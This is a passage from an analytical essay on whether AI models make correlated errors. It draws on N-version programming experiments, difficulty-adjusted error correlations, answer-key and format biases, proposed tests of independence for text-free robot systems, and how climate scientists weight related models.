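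A larger test followed in November. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks ranged from playing a tune on a toy piano to loading a washing machine. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

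The practice didn't change the models' weights, so everything they learned through a body was stored in their notes and code. When Astra stopped controlling the robot, the same network could go back to answering questions about history, with the same mistakes as before. Someone who asked the robot when a bridge opened and then asked the same model in a chat window would be consulting the same source twice.

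The models also succeeded and failed at some of the same tasks. In every episode, all the models walked to their goal without disturbing a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes with the piano, the abacus or the conveyor belt. But across 90 dishwasher episodes, the models got only five dishes into the rack. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, even though each had its own body and its own practice. This shared failure may simply have happened because limp cloth is hard to handle, or because the simulated hands were poorly suited to it.

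*Robot-Use Agents* notes that these systems now work with data other than text, so calling them language models is a little out of date. Astra couldn't have found the piano keys without learning from images, so some of its skill may come from sources other than writing. But it learned from the images in addition to the text, and any mistake it learned from the text is still there.

Some of these robots combine separate parts. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. If that controller learned to walk by trial and error, its errors may be unrelated to the language model's. The robot might slip on ice for a reason that has nothing to do with text, but it still depends on the language model to choose the right room.

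General-purpose models may reduce the variety among robots. Playground, a company that ranks robot controllers, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that language models now take the top two places in its index, ahead of any architecture built specially for robots. A few companies already supply most of the leading chatbots. If robot makers switch to those companies' models too, an error in one model could affect chatbots, warehouse robots and kitchen robots at once.

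### What language carries and what it leaves out

The experience argument would be stronger if text left out large parts of the world. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words that people had rated in earlier surveys. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally exciting a thing is. Others concerned the senses, such as how much people experience it by smell or touch, or movement, such as how much they use their hands or feet when they deal with it.

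The models' ratings matched people's well on qualities unrelated to the senses, less well on sensory ones, and least well on movement. The models also trained on images were closer to people on qualities connected with vision. All four models were weak in the same areas, which suggests that text leaves out some information about the senses and movement, and that adding another text-trained model won't supply it. A system that had learned by handling objects might have the missing information.

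But the study compares the models with human judgement, not with the truth. If a model rates a rose as having less to do with smell than people do, no measurement of roses can prove the model wrong. The models date from 2023, and later ones have learned from far more images. Xu and colleagues also didn't test a robot, so they don't show that a robot's experience would fill the gap.

People blind from birth can learn a lot about how things look through language. In a 2019 study, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 blind and 55 sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture. They disagreed most about colour, although sighted people find colour the easiest of these to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people seem to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives,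 rather than mainly memorizing descriptions such as "elephants are grey".

Kim, Bedny and two colleagues studied colour more closely in 2021. Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they gave similar explanations. They also reasoned alike about imaginary objects. The blind adults had learned through language what colour is for more reliably than they had learned the colours of particular things.

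Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992) asked people with red-green colour blindness to judge how similar various colours were. When participants had only the colours' names, their answers were close to those of people with normal vision. When the same participants looked at the colours, they judged reds and greens to be much more alike. What they had learned from other people about how colours relate differed from what they saw for themselves.

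A person born blind can correctly say that strawberries are red, but only by repeating what sighted people have reported. A text-trained model can likewise describe the taste of lemons correctly without having tasted one. In both cases, agreement with someone who has seen or tasted the thing isn't a second observation of it. A robot's correct answer about how heavy or slippery something is also doesn't show that it learned this through its body, because the answer may have come from text. Distinguishing these sources requires experiments designed for the purpose.

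### Independence on a few questions

Some AI systems already learn without human text. AlphaZero learned chess this way, and walking controllers do so in simulation. V-JEPA 2 comes close by learning from video. But each can answer only a narrow range of questions, which limits its value as a check on models trained on human text.

Suppose a language model has accepted 100 false claims on many subjects, and 3 of them concern how objects move. A video model trained without text that catches 90% of false claims about motion, but can't judge any others, would catch about 3 of the 100. Now suppose a second language model checks the same claims. If each language model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second would catch 45 of the 100. The video model could still be the better choice for someone designing a crane, if all the claims that matter are about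 moving loads.

The systems that can discuss almost anything, including Gemini Robotics and a humanoid under Astra's control, were built from models trained on text. Through practice, some of them may have corrected part of what they learned from text, as the laboratory robot could correct a melting point. Nobody seems to have measured whether robot training makes a model's factual errors less correlated with those of the model it started from. Until someone does, a robot's answer to a factual question is best treated as coming from the same lineage as the chatbot it was built from.

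## Whether shared errors come from shared text or from hard questions

Training a system without text makes its errors more independent only if shared errors come from text rather than from questions that are hard for everyone. Both explanations predict many of the same measurements, so people who accept the same correlations can still disagree about how independent the models are. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with human-written programs.

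### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers who needed very reliable software sometimes had separate teams write the same program, then ran the versions side by side and used the majority's output. They expected this method, called N-version programming, to make failures extremely rare because they assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

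Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to check 15 conditions, mostly geometric, on a set of radar points and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. They judged its outputs against those of another version that had already been through several million tests.

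Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The shared mistakes were subtle. To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student checked for only one of these values. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. In the first analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities.

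Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder than others, or that people tend to have the same misconceptions. Testing could also remove one-off mistakes more easily than common ones. They didn't think the specification caused the shared errors. We can't entirely rule out shared text, because the students could consult the same reference books. Still, their results are good evidence that people who don't copy each other can make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance.

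Even so, the average majority vote among three versions was about ten times as reliable as the average single version, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), although some trios did worse than some single programs.

### How hard questions make errors correlate

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why separately written programs should fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a separately built system fails on question x. For any particular question, two such systems fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all questions gives

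P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term, E[θ]², is the rate at which the systems would fail together if their errors were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across questions, which is zero only if every question is equally hard. Otherwise, the systems fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, and their errors have a correlation of Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ])).

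For example, suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard. On any given question, two systems fail independently, each with a probability of 5% if the question is easy and 65% if it is hard. Each system's overall error rate is 11%. If their errors were uncorrelated across questions, both would fail on 1.21% of them, but both actually fail on 4.45%. Their errors correlate at 0.33, although the systems have no shared ancestry.

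The correlation arises because one system's failure is a sign that the question is hard. A tenth of the questions in the example are hard, but 59% of each system's failures fall on them. Learning that one system failed therefore raises the probability that the other failed too from 11% to about 40%.

Eckhardt and Lee stress that variation in difficulty matters, not its level. Two systems that each have a 40% chance of failing on any given question make independent errors, even though they both fail on 16% of questions. They also show that adding systems can eventually make a majority vote less accurate. In the example above, the majority vote of three or five systems is wrong on about 7.8% of questions, but the rate rises towards 10% as the group grows, because the majority vote of a large group is wrong on nearly every hard question.

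### Hard for which systems?

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this result to systems built by different methods, which may find different questions hard. If one method fails on question x with probability θ_A(x) and the other with probability θ_B(x), then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when questions that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the systems then fail together less often than independent ones would. The table applies this to the earlier example. A tenth of the questions are again hard for each method.

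| Overlap between the two sets of hard questions | Both systems fail | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.45% | 0.33 |
| Half | 2.65% | 0.15 |
| None | 0.85% | −0.04 |

Littlewood and colleagues point out that a question's difficulty, θ, depends on how people build the systems as well as on the question itself. If every AI model learned a bridge's opening date from the same misprinted page, almost every model would get that date wrong, so θ would be close to 1. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the effect of shared text would then count as difficulty. Separating the two causes would require knowing whether the question would still be hard for a system that had learned from other sources.

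In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1980s specification to 23 AI models working in five coding tools, and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million more. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the tool or language often didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs of faulty programs written with different coding tools, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs.

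Most of these failures came from one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the radii are 13 and 5.

The models may have learned this shortcut from the same code and textbooks, which is why Ron and colleagues list shared training text as a possible confounder. Or anyone who remembers that three points determine a circle may be inclined to take it. A later analysis of the students' programs also traced most of their joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometry. Since the students hadn't learned to program from the web, this supports the explanation that shared errors come from hard questions, but it doesn't show how much of the overlap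 between the models' errors is due to difficulty.

Voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs voting by majority. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. The other programs averaged about 173 failures each, so the gain from voting was modest for them.

### Measuring difficulty by human disagreement

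One way to separate the causes is to estimate how hard each question is and see whether the models still err together on questions of similar difficulty. Kohli did this for the panel of nine AI judges. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted an item as harder when they disagreed more.

Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then simulated nine judges that made mistakes independently within each group. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 72% for the real panel. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the real panel's shortfall. With ten groups it explained 13.5%, and at most about a third on any of the three datasets.

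Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same group, which preserves the effect of measured difficulty but breaks other links between judges' errors. The average error correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, which suggests that most of the correlation comes from something other than difficulty.

But what people disagree about may not be what confuses a language model, and the rank correlation between people's disagreement and the judges' own disagreement was only 0.30. An imprecise measure of difficulty can miss almost all of its effect. In the earlier example, difficulty causes all of the 0.33 correlation. Suppose someone uses a rough measure to sort those questions into two halves, so that 15% of one half are hard and 5% of the other. Shuffling errors within each half would leave a correlation of only 0.009, so difficulty would seem to explain less than 3% of the original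 correlation.

Two of Kohli's other results are harder to explain by difficulty alone. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. And when all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. If the judges were just confused, their mistakes would probably be spread more evenly. They seem to share a tendency to see contradictions where people don't, which could come from common training text, similar post-training or how they understood the instructions.

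### Estimating difficulty from the models' own answers

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, studied 395 models on 27,842 questions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The median CAPA score was 0.498 before any adjustment for difficulty. After the adjustment, the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018, which suggests that almost no shared error was left. The two numbers are on different scales, so the difference between them isn't the exact size of the effect.

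Zinner used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to analyze exams. It gives each model a skill s and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, meaning how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

The fitting procedure chooses these values to match the models' answers as closely as possible. Because it estimates difficulty from those answers, an easy question is one that is easy for the models in the study, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains for this kind of analysis.

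This means the adjustment can remove the effect of shared text as well as the effect of difficulty. If all 395 models learned the same wrong date for a bridge, the procedure would give that question a very high difficulty. The formula would then predict that every model gets it wrong, leaving no shared error to attribute to shared text.

A simpler version of the adjustment shows the problem. It scores each model's answer to a question as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then subtracts the share of models that got that question wrong. The remainders for each question add up to zero across the models, so if the remainders of m models vary about equally, their average correlation must be −1/(m − 1), whatever caused the original errors. For nine models that is −0.125, even if they copied most of their mistakes from one website.

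Zinner cautions that the small remainder doesn't prove that the models are independent. Only about 4% of the possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. In a new test, ten models answered the same 1,500 fresh questions, and models from different families still showed a small positive dependence of 0.068 after the adjustment.

| | Kohli | Zinner |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the difficulty estimate | Disagreement among 100 people per item | The models' own answers |
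| Models | 9 | 395 |
| Before adjustment | Mean error correlation 0.391 | Median CAPA 0.498 |
| Result | Difficulty alone gives a correlation of 0.060 | Median remaining correlation −0.018 |
| Likely bias | Credits too little to difficulty | Credits too much to difficulty |

The results are therefore less contradictory than they look. For Kohli's judges, question difficulty could account for anything from about 0.06 of the correlation to most of it.

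### The same models in different company

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made the same kind of adjustment to the two public leaderboards on which models had often picked the same wrong options. When they gave each answer option its own difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly, and some turned slightly negative. Garg had co-written the earlier study of those leaderboards, and Raghavan had co-written the model of two firms hiring from one algorithm's list, so neither had an obvious reason to want the effect to disappear.

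They then tested whether the adjustment could hide real dependence. When they fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed hardly correlated, even though they probably share much of their design and training. Correlations among the OpenAI models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. These had correctly answered some questions that OpenAI's models missed, so the procedure could no longer treat those questions as hard for everyone.

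Jo and colleagues found the same pattern in a more controlled experiment. They trained 57 small programs to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many simple decision rules. The random forests' errors seemed uncorrelated when these programs were analyzed alone, but correlated when the analysis also included other kinds of program and 25 artificial ones with independent errors.

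These experiments suggest that item response theory can't separate the difficulty of a question from the effect of shared text if every model in the analysis learned from that text. Adding more chatbots trained on Common Crawl may reveal what is peculiar to one company's models, but not a mistake that all of them learned from the web.

Jo and colleagues also prove that no amount of data on right and wrong answers would settle this by itself. For any pattern of joint errors, an analyst who allows complicated enough hidden question properties can find some set that makes the models independent once those properties are known. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand, from knowledge of how the models and questions were made, which kinds of similarity should count as difficulty.

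When Jo and colleagues described each model on Hugging Face's leaderboard by two skills instead of one, the models split into two clusters. The clusters matched the models' families and contributors better than they matched any subject the models were good at, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the correlation on that leaderboard reflects the models' origins. For Helm, they couldn't tell whether the models were nearly independent or too similar for the method to detect their dependence. The Hugging Face result mostly concerns related models, so it doesn't show how much training on the same web pages makes unrelated models alike.

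### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key also make models seem to err together. The effect is small for weak models but could account for most of the correlation among strong ones. Suppose the key is faulty on 5% of questions, so that every answer to them counts as wrong, and two models make independent mistakes on the rest. Their measured errors correlate at 0.10 if each model gets 30% of the remaining questions wrong, and at 0.71 if each gets 2% wrong.

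Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the answer key for their rough-estimate questions and flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong. Removing those items changed the average error that the models shared on a question by only 5.3%, so wrong answers in the key weren't the main cause of that shared error. Their models were fairly weak, though, and wrong answers in the key could have a larger effect among the best current models.

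An answer key can also be correct but imprecise. The key for a second set of questions, from the Science Olympiad, gives only the power of ten in each answer. If the true quantity is 8 million, the key gives 1 million, and every model that answers 8 million seems to have overestimated by a factor of eight.

In Ron and colleagues' experiment, some failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. It allowed two ways of testing an angle, which gave different results in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs that used a different method from the reference program counted as faulty.

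### Answer formats and favourite letters

The format of a question can also make errors coincide. Some models prefer certain answer letters, which matters most when they guess. Two models that know nothing about the subject of a four-option test might each choose "A" 90% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other letters. Both would usually be right when the answer is A and nearly always wrong otherwise. If each letter is correct equally often, their errors would correlate at 0.75, even though the models share no knowledge or false beliefs about the subject.

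Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such habits by giving 24 models the same 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options along by one letter each time so that the correct answer appeared once at each of A, B, C and D. If models miss a question because they lack the knowledge to answer it, they should miss it wherever the correct answer appears, but if they miss it because they prefer certain letters, whether they miss it should depend on the correct answer's letter.

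Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the models' errors followed the letter of the correct answer more closely than the question itself. A question's fit to this pattern correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the fit of earlier questions that had the same correct letter, but at no more than 0.16 with its own earlier fit. Much of this came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its answers to the original version. The pattern became much weaker when Ali removed that model.

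To cancel the effect of guessing by letter, Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions. A slight excess of shared structure remained, near the limit of what chance could produce. It seemed to depend mainly on two pairs of nearly identical models, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests common lineage more than common difficulty. But Ali estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so the analysis could easily have missed a false belief that all 24 models had learned from the same text.

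A preference for certain letters can't explain most of the shared errors in Kohli's main test, where the judges answered with words. Reversing the order of the labels in the instructions barely changed the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, from 2.18 to 2.15. But in a separate test where the judges chose the better of two replies, all nine somewhat favoured the reply labelled A, despite instructions not to.

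Models can also fail together because of what they receive along with the question. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, they failed together 4.3 times as often, although their training text and the difficulty of the original questions had not changed. The same could happen if several models relied on one search engine that returned the same false report to all of them. Part of the correlation measured in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

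## What evidence would show that a system is independent

Suppose a company builds a robot that learns only through its cameras and arms, and claims that the robot's judgements are independent of language models' judgements. A low error correlation with GPT or Claude wouldn't be enough to support the claim, because a system that guessed at random would have one too. The claim becomes testable if the company and its critics agree beforehand which conditions the robot must meet and which results would count against the claim.

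### Four conditions

To show that a system is independent, its developers first need a complete record of what it learned from. The record must show that they used no text, no labels derived from text and no components trained on text. Text can influence a system through its starting weights, a program that selects suitable videos, a model that grades a robot's attempts, or a simulated world that a language model wrote. The leading robot controllers don't meet this requirement because they started from models such as Gemini.

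Studying the system's behaviour can't replace such a record. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) describes an experiment in which Remmers and colleagues used a modular framework to generate related models of how water moves through a landscape. They knew how the models' code was related but couldn't fully reconstruct those relationships from the models' outputs.

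The system must also be about as accurate as the text-trained models it is compared with. Someone who answers by tossing a coin makes errors unrelated to anyone else's, but adds no information. A weak system can also look more independent than it is. If a text-trained model is wrong on 10% of questions and the new system on 40%, their errors can't correlate above 0.41, even if the new system repeats all of the other model's mistakes. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the new system with smaller text-trained models that make about as many errors.

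Researchers need to measure how hard each question is without using the answers of the models being tested. Otherwise, a question would seem hard when the models had all learned the same mistake from the web. Kohli used disagreement among people to measure difficulty, but the questions people disagree on may not be the ones that confuse a model. Questions about physical events allow a better method because the experimenter can set the difficulty. For example, when two blocks collide in a film, judging which is heavier is harder if their weights differ by 5% than if they differ by 50%.

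Finally, on equally difficult questions, the newcomer's errors must correlate less with those of text-trained models than errors correlate between text-trained models from different developers. Requiring zero correlation would be too strict, because no measure of difficulty is perfect, and whatever it misses can raise both correlations. The comparison also needs several text-trained models, because a newcomer that correlated at 0.2 with just one could still be an ordinary text-trained model. The average correlation among Kohli's judges was 0.391, but pairs from different developers ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

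### Varying data and architecture separately

Even if a system met all four conditions, the cause of its independence would be unclear, because robot controllers differ from chatbots in both architecture and training data. A crossed design, which combines every data source with every architecture, can separate the two causes. Researchers could use three data sources (modern web text, text from before 1931, and video and robot recordings without text) and two architectures (a transformer and Mamba). Training two models per combination, each from a different random seed, would produce 12 models and 66 pairs. Six pairs would differ only in seed, 12 in seed and architecture, 24 in seed and data source, and 24 in all three.

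The copies that differ only in their seed show roughly how alike two models can be, because models with different data or architecture should rarely be more alike than these. The models trained on old text, like talkie, are an intermediate case, since their text has different authors but is still human writing. If errors correlated at 0.6 between seeds, 0.55 between architectures, and 0.15 between models trained on web text and models trained without text, data would matter much more than architecture. Training each architecture on each kind of data also lets researchers check whether architecture matters more for models that learned without text.

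The table gives the error correlation each of the four views would predict among equally accurate systems on equally difficult questions. The last two rows add comparisons outside the crossed design. Supporters of these views haven't given numerical predictions, so the entries are an interpretation of their arguments.

| Comparison | Models are a few sources | Differences give partial independence | Models learn the same world | Only learning outside text counts |
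|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | Highest | Highest | Highest | Highest |
| Same web text, different architectures | Almost as high | Clearly lower | Almost as high | Almost as high |
| Web text and pre-1931 text | Clearly lower | Somewhat lower | Almost as high | Almost as high |
| Web text and no text | Near zero | Clearly lower | Still high | Near zero |
| Two text-free systems with separate recordings | Near zero | Clearly lower | Still high | Near zero |
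| A text-trained model before and after practice in a robot | Almost as high | Somewhat lower | Almost as high | Lower if a body is enough; unchanged if any text disqualifies |

If changing the architecture clearly changed how correlated the models' errors were, that would favour the view that design gives partial independence. A clear drop in correlation for old text would suggest that overlap between particular texts matters, as the "few sources" view implies. Little change would suggest that any human writing leads to much the same errors. If the text-free models' errors stayed highly correlated with those of the text-trained ones, the better explanation would be that both learned about the same world.

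The view that models learn the same world also predicts that as text-free and text-trained models improve, they will place more of the same items close together. A test would need to correct for chance, as Gröger and colleagues did, and compare trained networks with untrained ones. Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment. It would be expensive with models of current size, but researchers could start with small models and questions about simple physical events.

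### What one independent system would add

Suppose a new judge passes the test and joins Kohli's nine, which were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Suppose also that it is as accurate as each of the nine and that its errors have the same correlation, r, with each judge's errors. The nine are interchangeable in this calculation, so the best weights for them are equal. That leaves two variables to combine, the nine judges' average and the new judge's score.

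If each judge's errors have a variance of 1, the variance of the nine judges' average is

V = (1 + 8 × 0.391) / 9 = 0.459

The covariance between this average and the newcomer's error is r. If the newcomer gets weight w and the average gets 1 − w, the combined error has variance

(1 − w)²V + w² + 2w(1 − w)r

This is smallest when w = (V − r) / (V + 1 − 2r). The effective number of models is 1 divided by the smallest variance:

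effective number = (V + 1 − 2r) / (V − r²)

| Newcomer's correlation with each judge | Best weight for the newcomer | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.391 | 10% | 2.21 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 2.53 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 2.81 |
| 0 | 31% | 3.18 |

Even these seemingly small gains would be hard to match by adding more text-trained models. It would take about 136 judges with a correlation of 0.391 to match the original nine plus one newcomer whose correlation with each of them is 0.2. If the newcomer's correlation were 0.1, no number of text-trained judges would be enough.

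How much an independent newcomer adds also depends on the weights. In a plain average of all ten, a fully independent newcomer would raise the effective number to only 2.62. But the best weights are hard to estimate. When Kohli weighted judges by how their errors correlated, the result was better than a majority vote on one dataset and worse on another.

A less accurate new model adds less. If its errors are independent but typically twice as large as the other models' errors, their variance is 4 instead of 1, and it adds only a quarter as much as an independent model that is as accurate as the others.

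The new model would be more useful for checking a single other model. If both accept 10% of false claims, the new model catches 55% of the other's mistakes when the correlation between their errors is 0.391, 72% when it is 0.2, and 90% when it is 0.

The test needs a moderate number of questions. Fisher's z, the standard way to compare correlations, converts a correlation r to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which makes its sampling error roughly 1/√(n − 3) for n questions. The correlations 0.391 and 0.2 become 0.413 and 0.203, a difference of 0.210. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need

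n = (2.80 / 0.210)² + 3 ≈ 180

This calculation assumes that the 0.391 is already known and that errors are normally distributed. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, it takes about 220 questions when each model is wrong 30% of the time and about 460 when each is wrong 10% of the time, because shared mistakes are then rare. Kohli found that estimates of the effective number stabilized after about 200 items. Detecting smaller differences takes many more questions. By Fisher's method, telling 0.391 from 0.3 takes about 740.

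### How climate scientists weight related models

Climate scientists have long combined models that are partly related. Research groups pool their models' results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes. But the groups often borrow each other's code. For example, several American models, a Canadian model, a British model and a Norwegian model all use the same scheme for calculating how radiation passes through clouds.

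Kuma and colleagues cite a 2011 estimate that 24 climate models were equivalent to about 8 independent ones. By Kish's formula, that would correspond to an average error correlation of about 0.09. This is far below the correlation for Kohli's judges, although the two estimates used different methods.

One way to adjust for this is to weight models by ancestry. Kuma and colleagues traced the code of 167 climate models, and a later version of their work, *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma, 2023), identifies 12 main families. Giving less weight to models from large families narrowed the gap between two model generations' average estimates of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles.

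Weighting AI models by lineage may bring only a modest gain. Suppose there are five models, three from one lineage and two from separate lineages. Errors correlate at 0.8 among the three related models and at 0.4 between every other pair. A plain average of all five is equivalent to 1.62 independent models. Giving each lineage a third of the weight raises this to 1.71. The gain is limited because errors still correlate between lineages.

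Another way to test independence is to measure how similar the models' outputs are, but accurate models give similar outputs even if they are unrelated. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues argue in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (2019) that two climate models shouldn't count as dependent just because both use the well-established equations of fluid flow. They want models to be independent only where the observations leave room for doubt.

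For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend taking one model from each institution, but dropping near copies from other institutions and keeping more than one model from the same institution if they really differ. This worked reasonably well for the climate models of the time. But when Kohli kept only the best judge from each of seven families, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Kohli's explanation is that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

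Abramowitz and colleagues also insist that researchers test weights on data they didn't use to choose them. One method is to treat one model as the real world, fit the other models' weights to its past, and check whether their weighted average predicts its future better than an equally weighted one. The review cites a study in which choosing models for their performance alone sometimes gave worse averages than choosing at random. For AI models, the equivalent test is to fit weights on one set of questions and try them on another subject or on later questions.

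Weighting models differently can't remove an error that they all make. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) divides a climate model's error into a part common to all models and a part unique to that model. Comparing models with each other reveals only the unique part. Finding the common part requires comparing them with observations or, for AI, with reliable answers from another source.

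Independent models can make correlated errors when they predict uncertain events, because chance in the real outcome affects every model's error. For example, if two unrelated and otherwise perfect climate models each generate their own chance variation, as large as the real climate's, their errors correlate at 0.5.

### Questioning a system that has no language

A text-free system can't read a question or write an answer, so researchers need another way to find out what it has learned. The simplest is to attach a language model, but this can bring back the dependence they are trying to avoid. Suppose the text-free system's own errors are unrelated to those of text-trained models, but the attached language model contributes a quarter of the combined error variance, and its errors correlate at 0.6 with those of other language models. The combined system's errors then correlate with those of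 other language models at 0.6 × √0.25, or 0.3. Adding the combined system to Kohli's nine judges raises the effective number to 2.33, compared with 3.18 if its errors were unrelated to theirs.

Researchers could measure how much the language interface contributes to a system's dependence by attaching the same language model to an untrained network. If the errors of that combination also correlated with those of chatbots, at least some of the dependence would come from the interface.

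Some questions don't need language. A robot can show which of two blocks it expects to be heavier by how hard it pulls, and researchers can measure how surprised a video model is by an impossible event. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a more general method called an inductive bias probe. It works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers propose a theory of how the world works, which determines which situations are really the same.
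2. They make many small datasets consistent with the theory.
3. They train a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and have it predict cases it hasn't seen.
4. They check whether it treats situations that the theory counts as the same alike, and situations that the theory counts as different differently.

Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer trained only on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. But when they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law that changed depending on which solar systems they used. Testing only its predictions of a planet's next position wouldn't have revealed this.

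The probe doesn't use language, but it still depends on people's ideas because someone must propose the theory to test. A system that understood orbits through a concept no physicist had thought of could fail the probe.

The questions and answer keys usually come from people too. If a key contains a common human misconception, text-trained models may get credit for repeating it while a text-free system loses marks for answering correctly. Some keys come from language models. Kohli avoided the benchmark RewardBench 2 partly because some of its answers came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. Whenever possible, researchers should get the answer by measurement, for instance by dropping an object and recording what happens.

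Some mistakes can be found without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired contradictory claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. The check misses the mistake if both models accept only the false claim. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers.

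A robot could meet all four conditions and still share blind spots with its makers, because the conditions test independence from text but not from every human choice, such as the choice of sensors and tasks. For example, two robots with the same kind of camera may both miss a glass door, even if neither learned from text. Separate teams could test how much these choices matter by using different sensors and choosing tasks without consulting each other.

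### Rediscovering a known law

If a system that had learned nothing from human writing worked out a law of physics from its own measurements, its agreement with the textbooks would be separate evidence for the law. The result would also show that the system could learn something general without being told.

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete recent attempt, a program that receives data from 46 experiments with balls, springs and sloping planes. The program starts without definitions of mass or energy. It searches for formulas that fit the data, turns useful quantities into named concepts, and then tries to extend laws that worked in some experiments to others. It found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws per run, including the conservation of energy and Newton's second law.

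In one experiment, the program defined a ball's mass by how far the ball stretched a hanging spring. In another, it defined mass by how quickly the ball oscillated on a spring. Physicists call these gravitational and inertial mass. The program found that the two were numerically equal and kept only one definition. The order in which it discovered concepts varied considerably between runs, which suggests that it wasn't following a fixed script.

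Still, people had designed the experiments, divided the world into balls, springs and planes, supplied coordinates for space and time, and limited the formulas to algebra and differentiation. The researchers also simulated the measurements by solving the equations of Newtonian mechanics and adding random errors, so the program was recovering laws that they had used to make the data.

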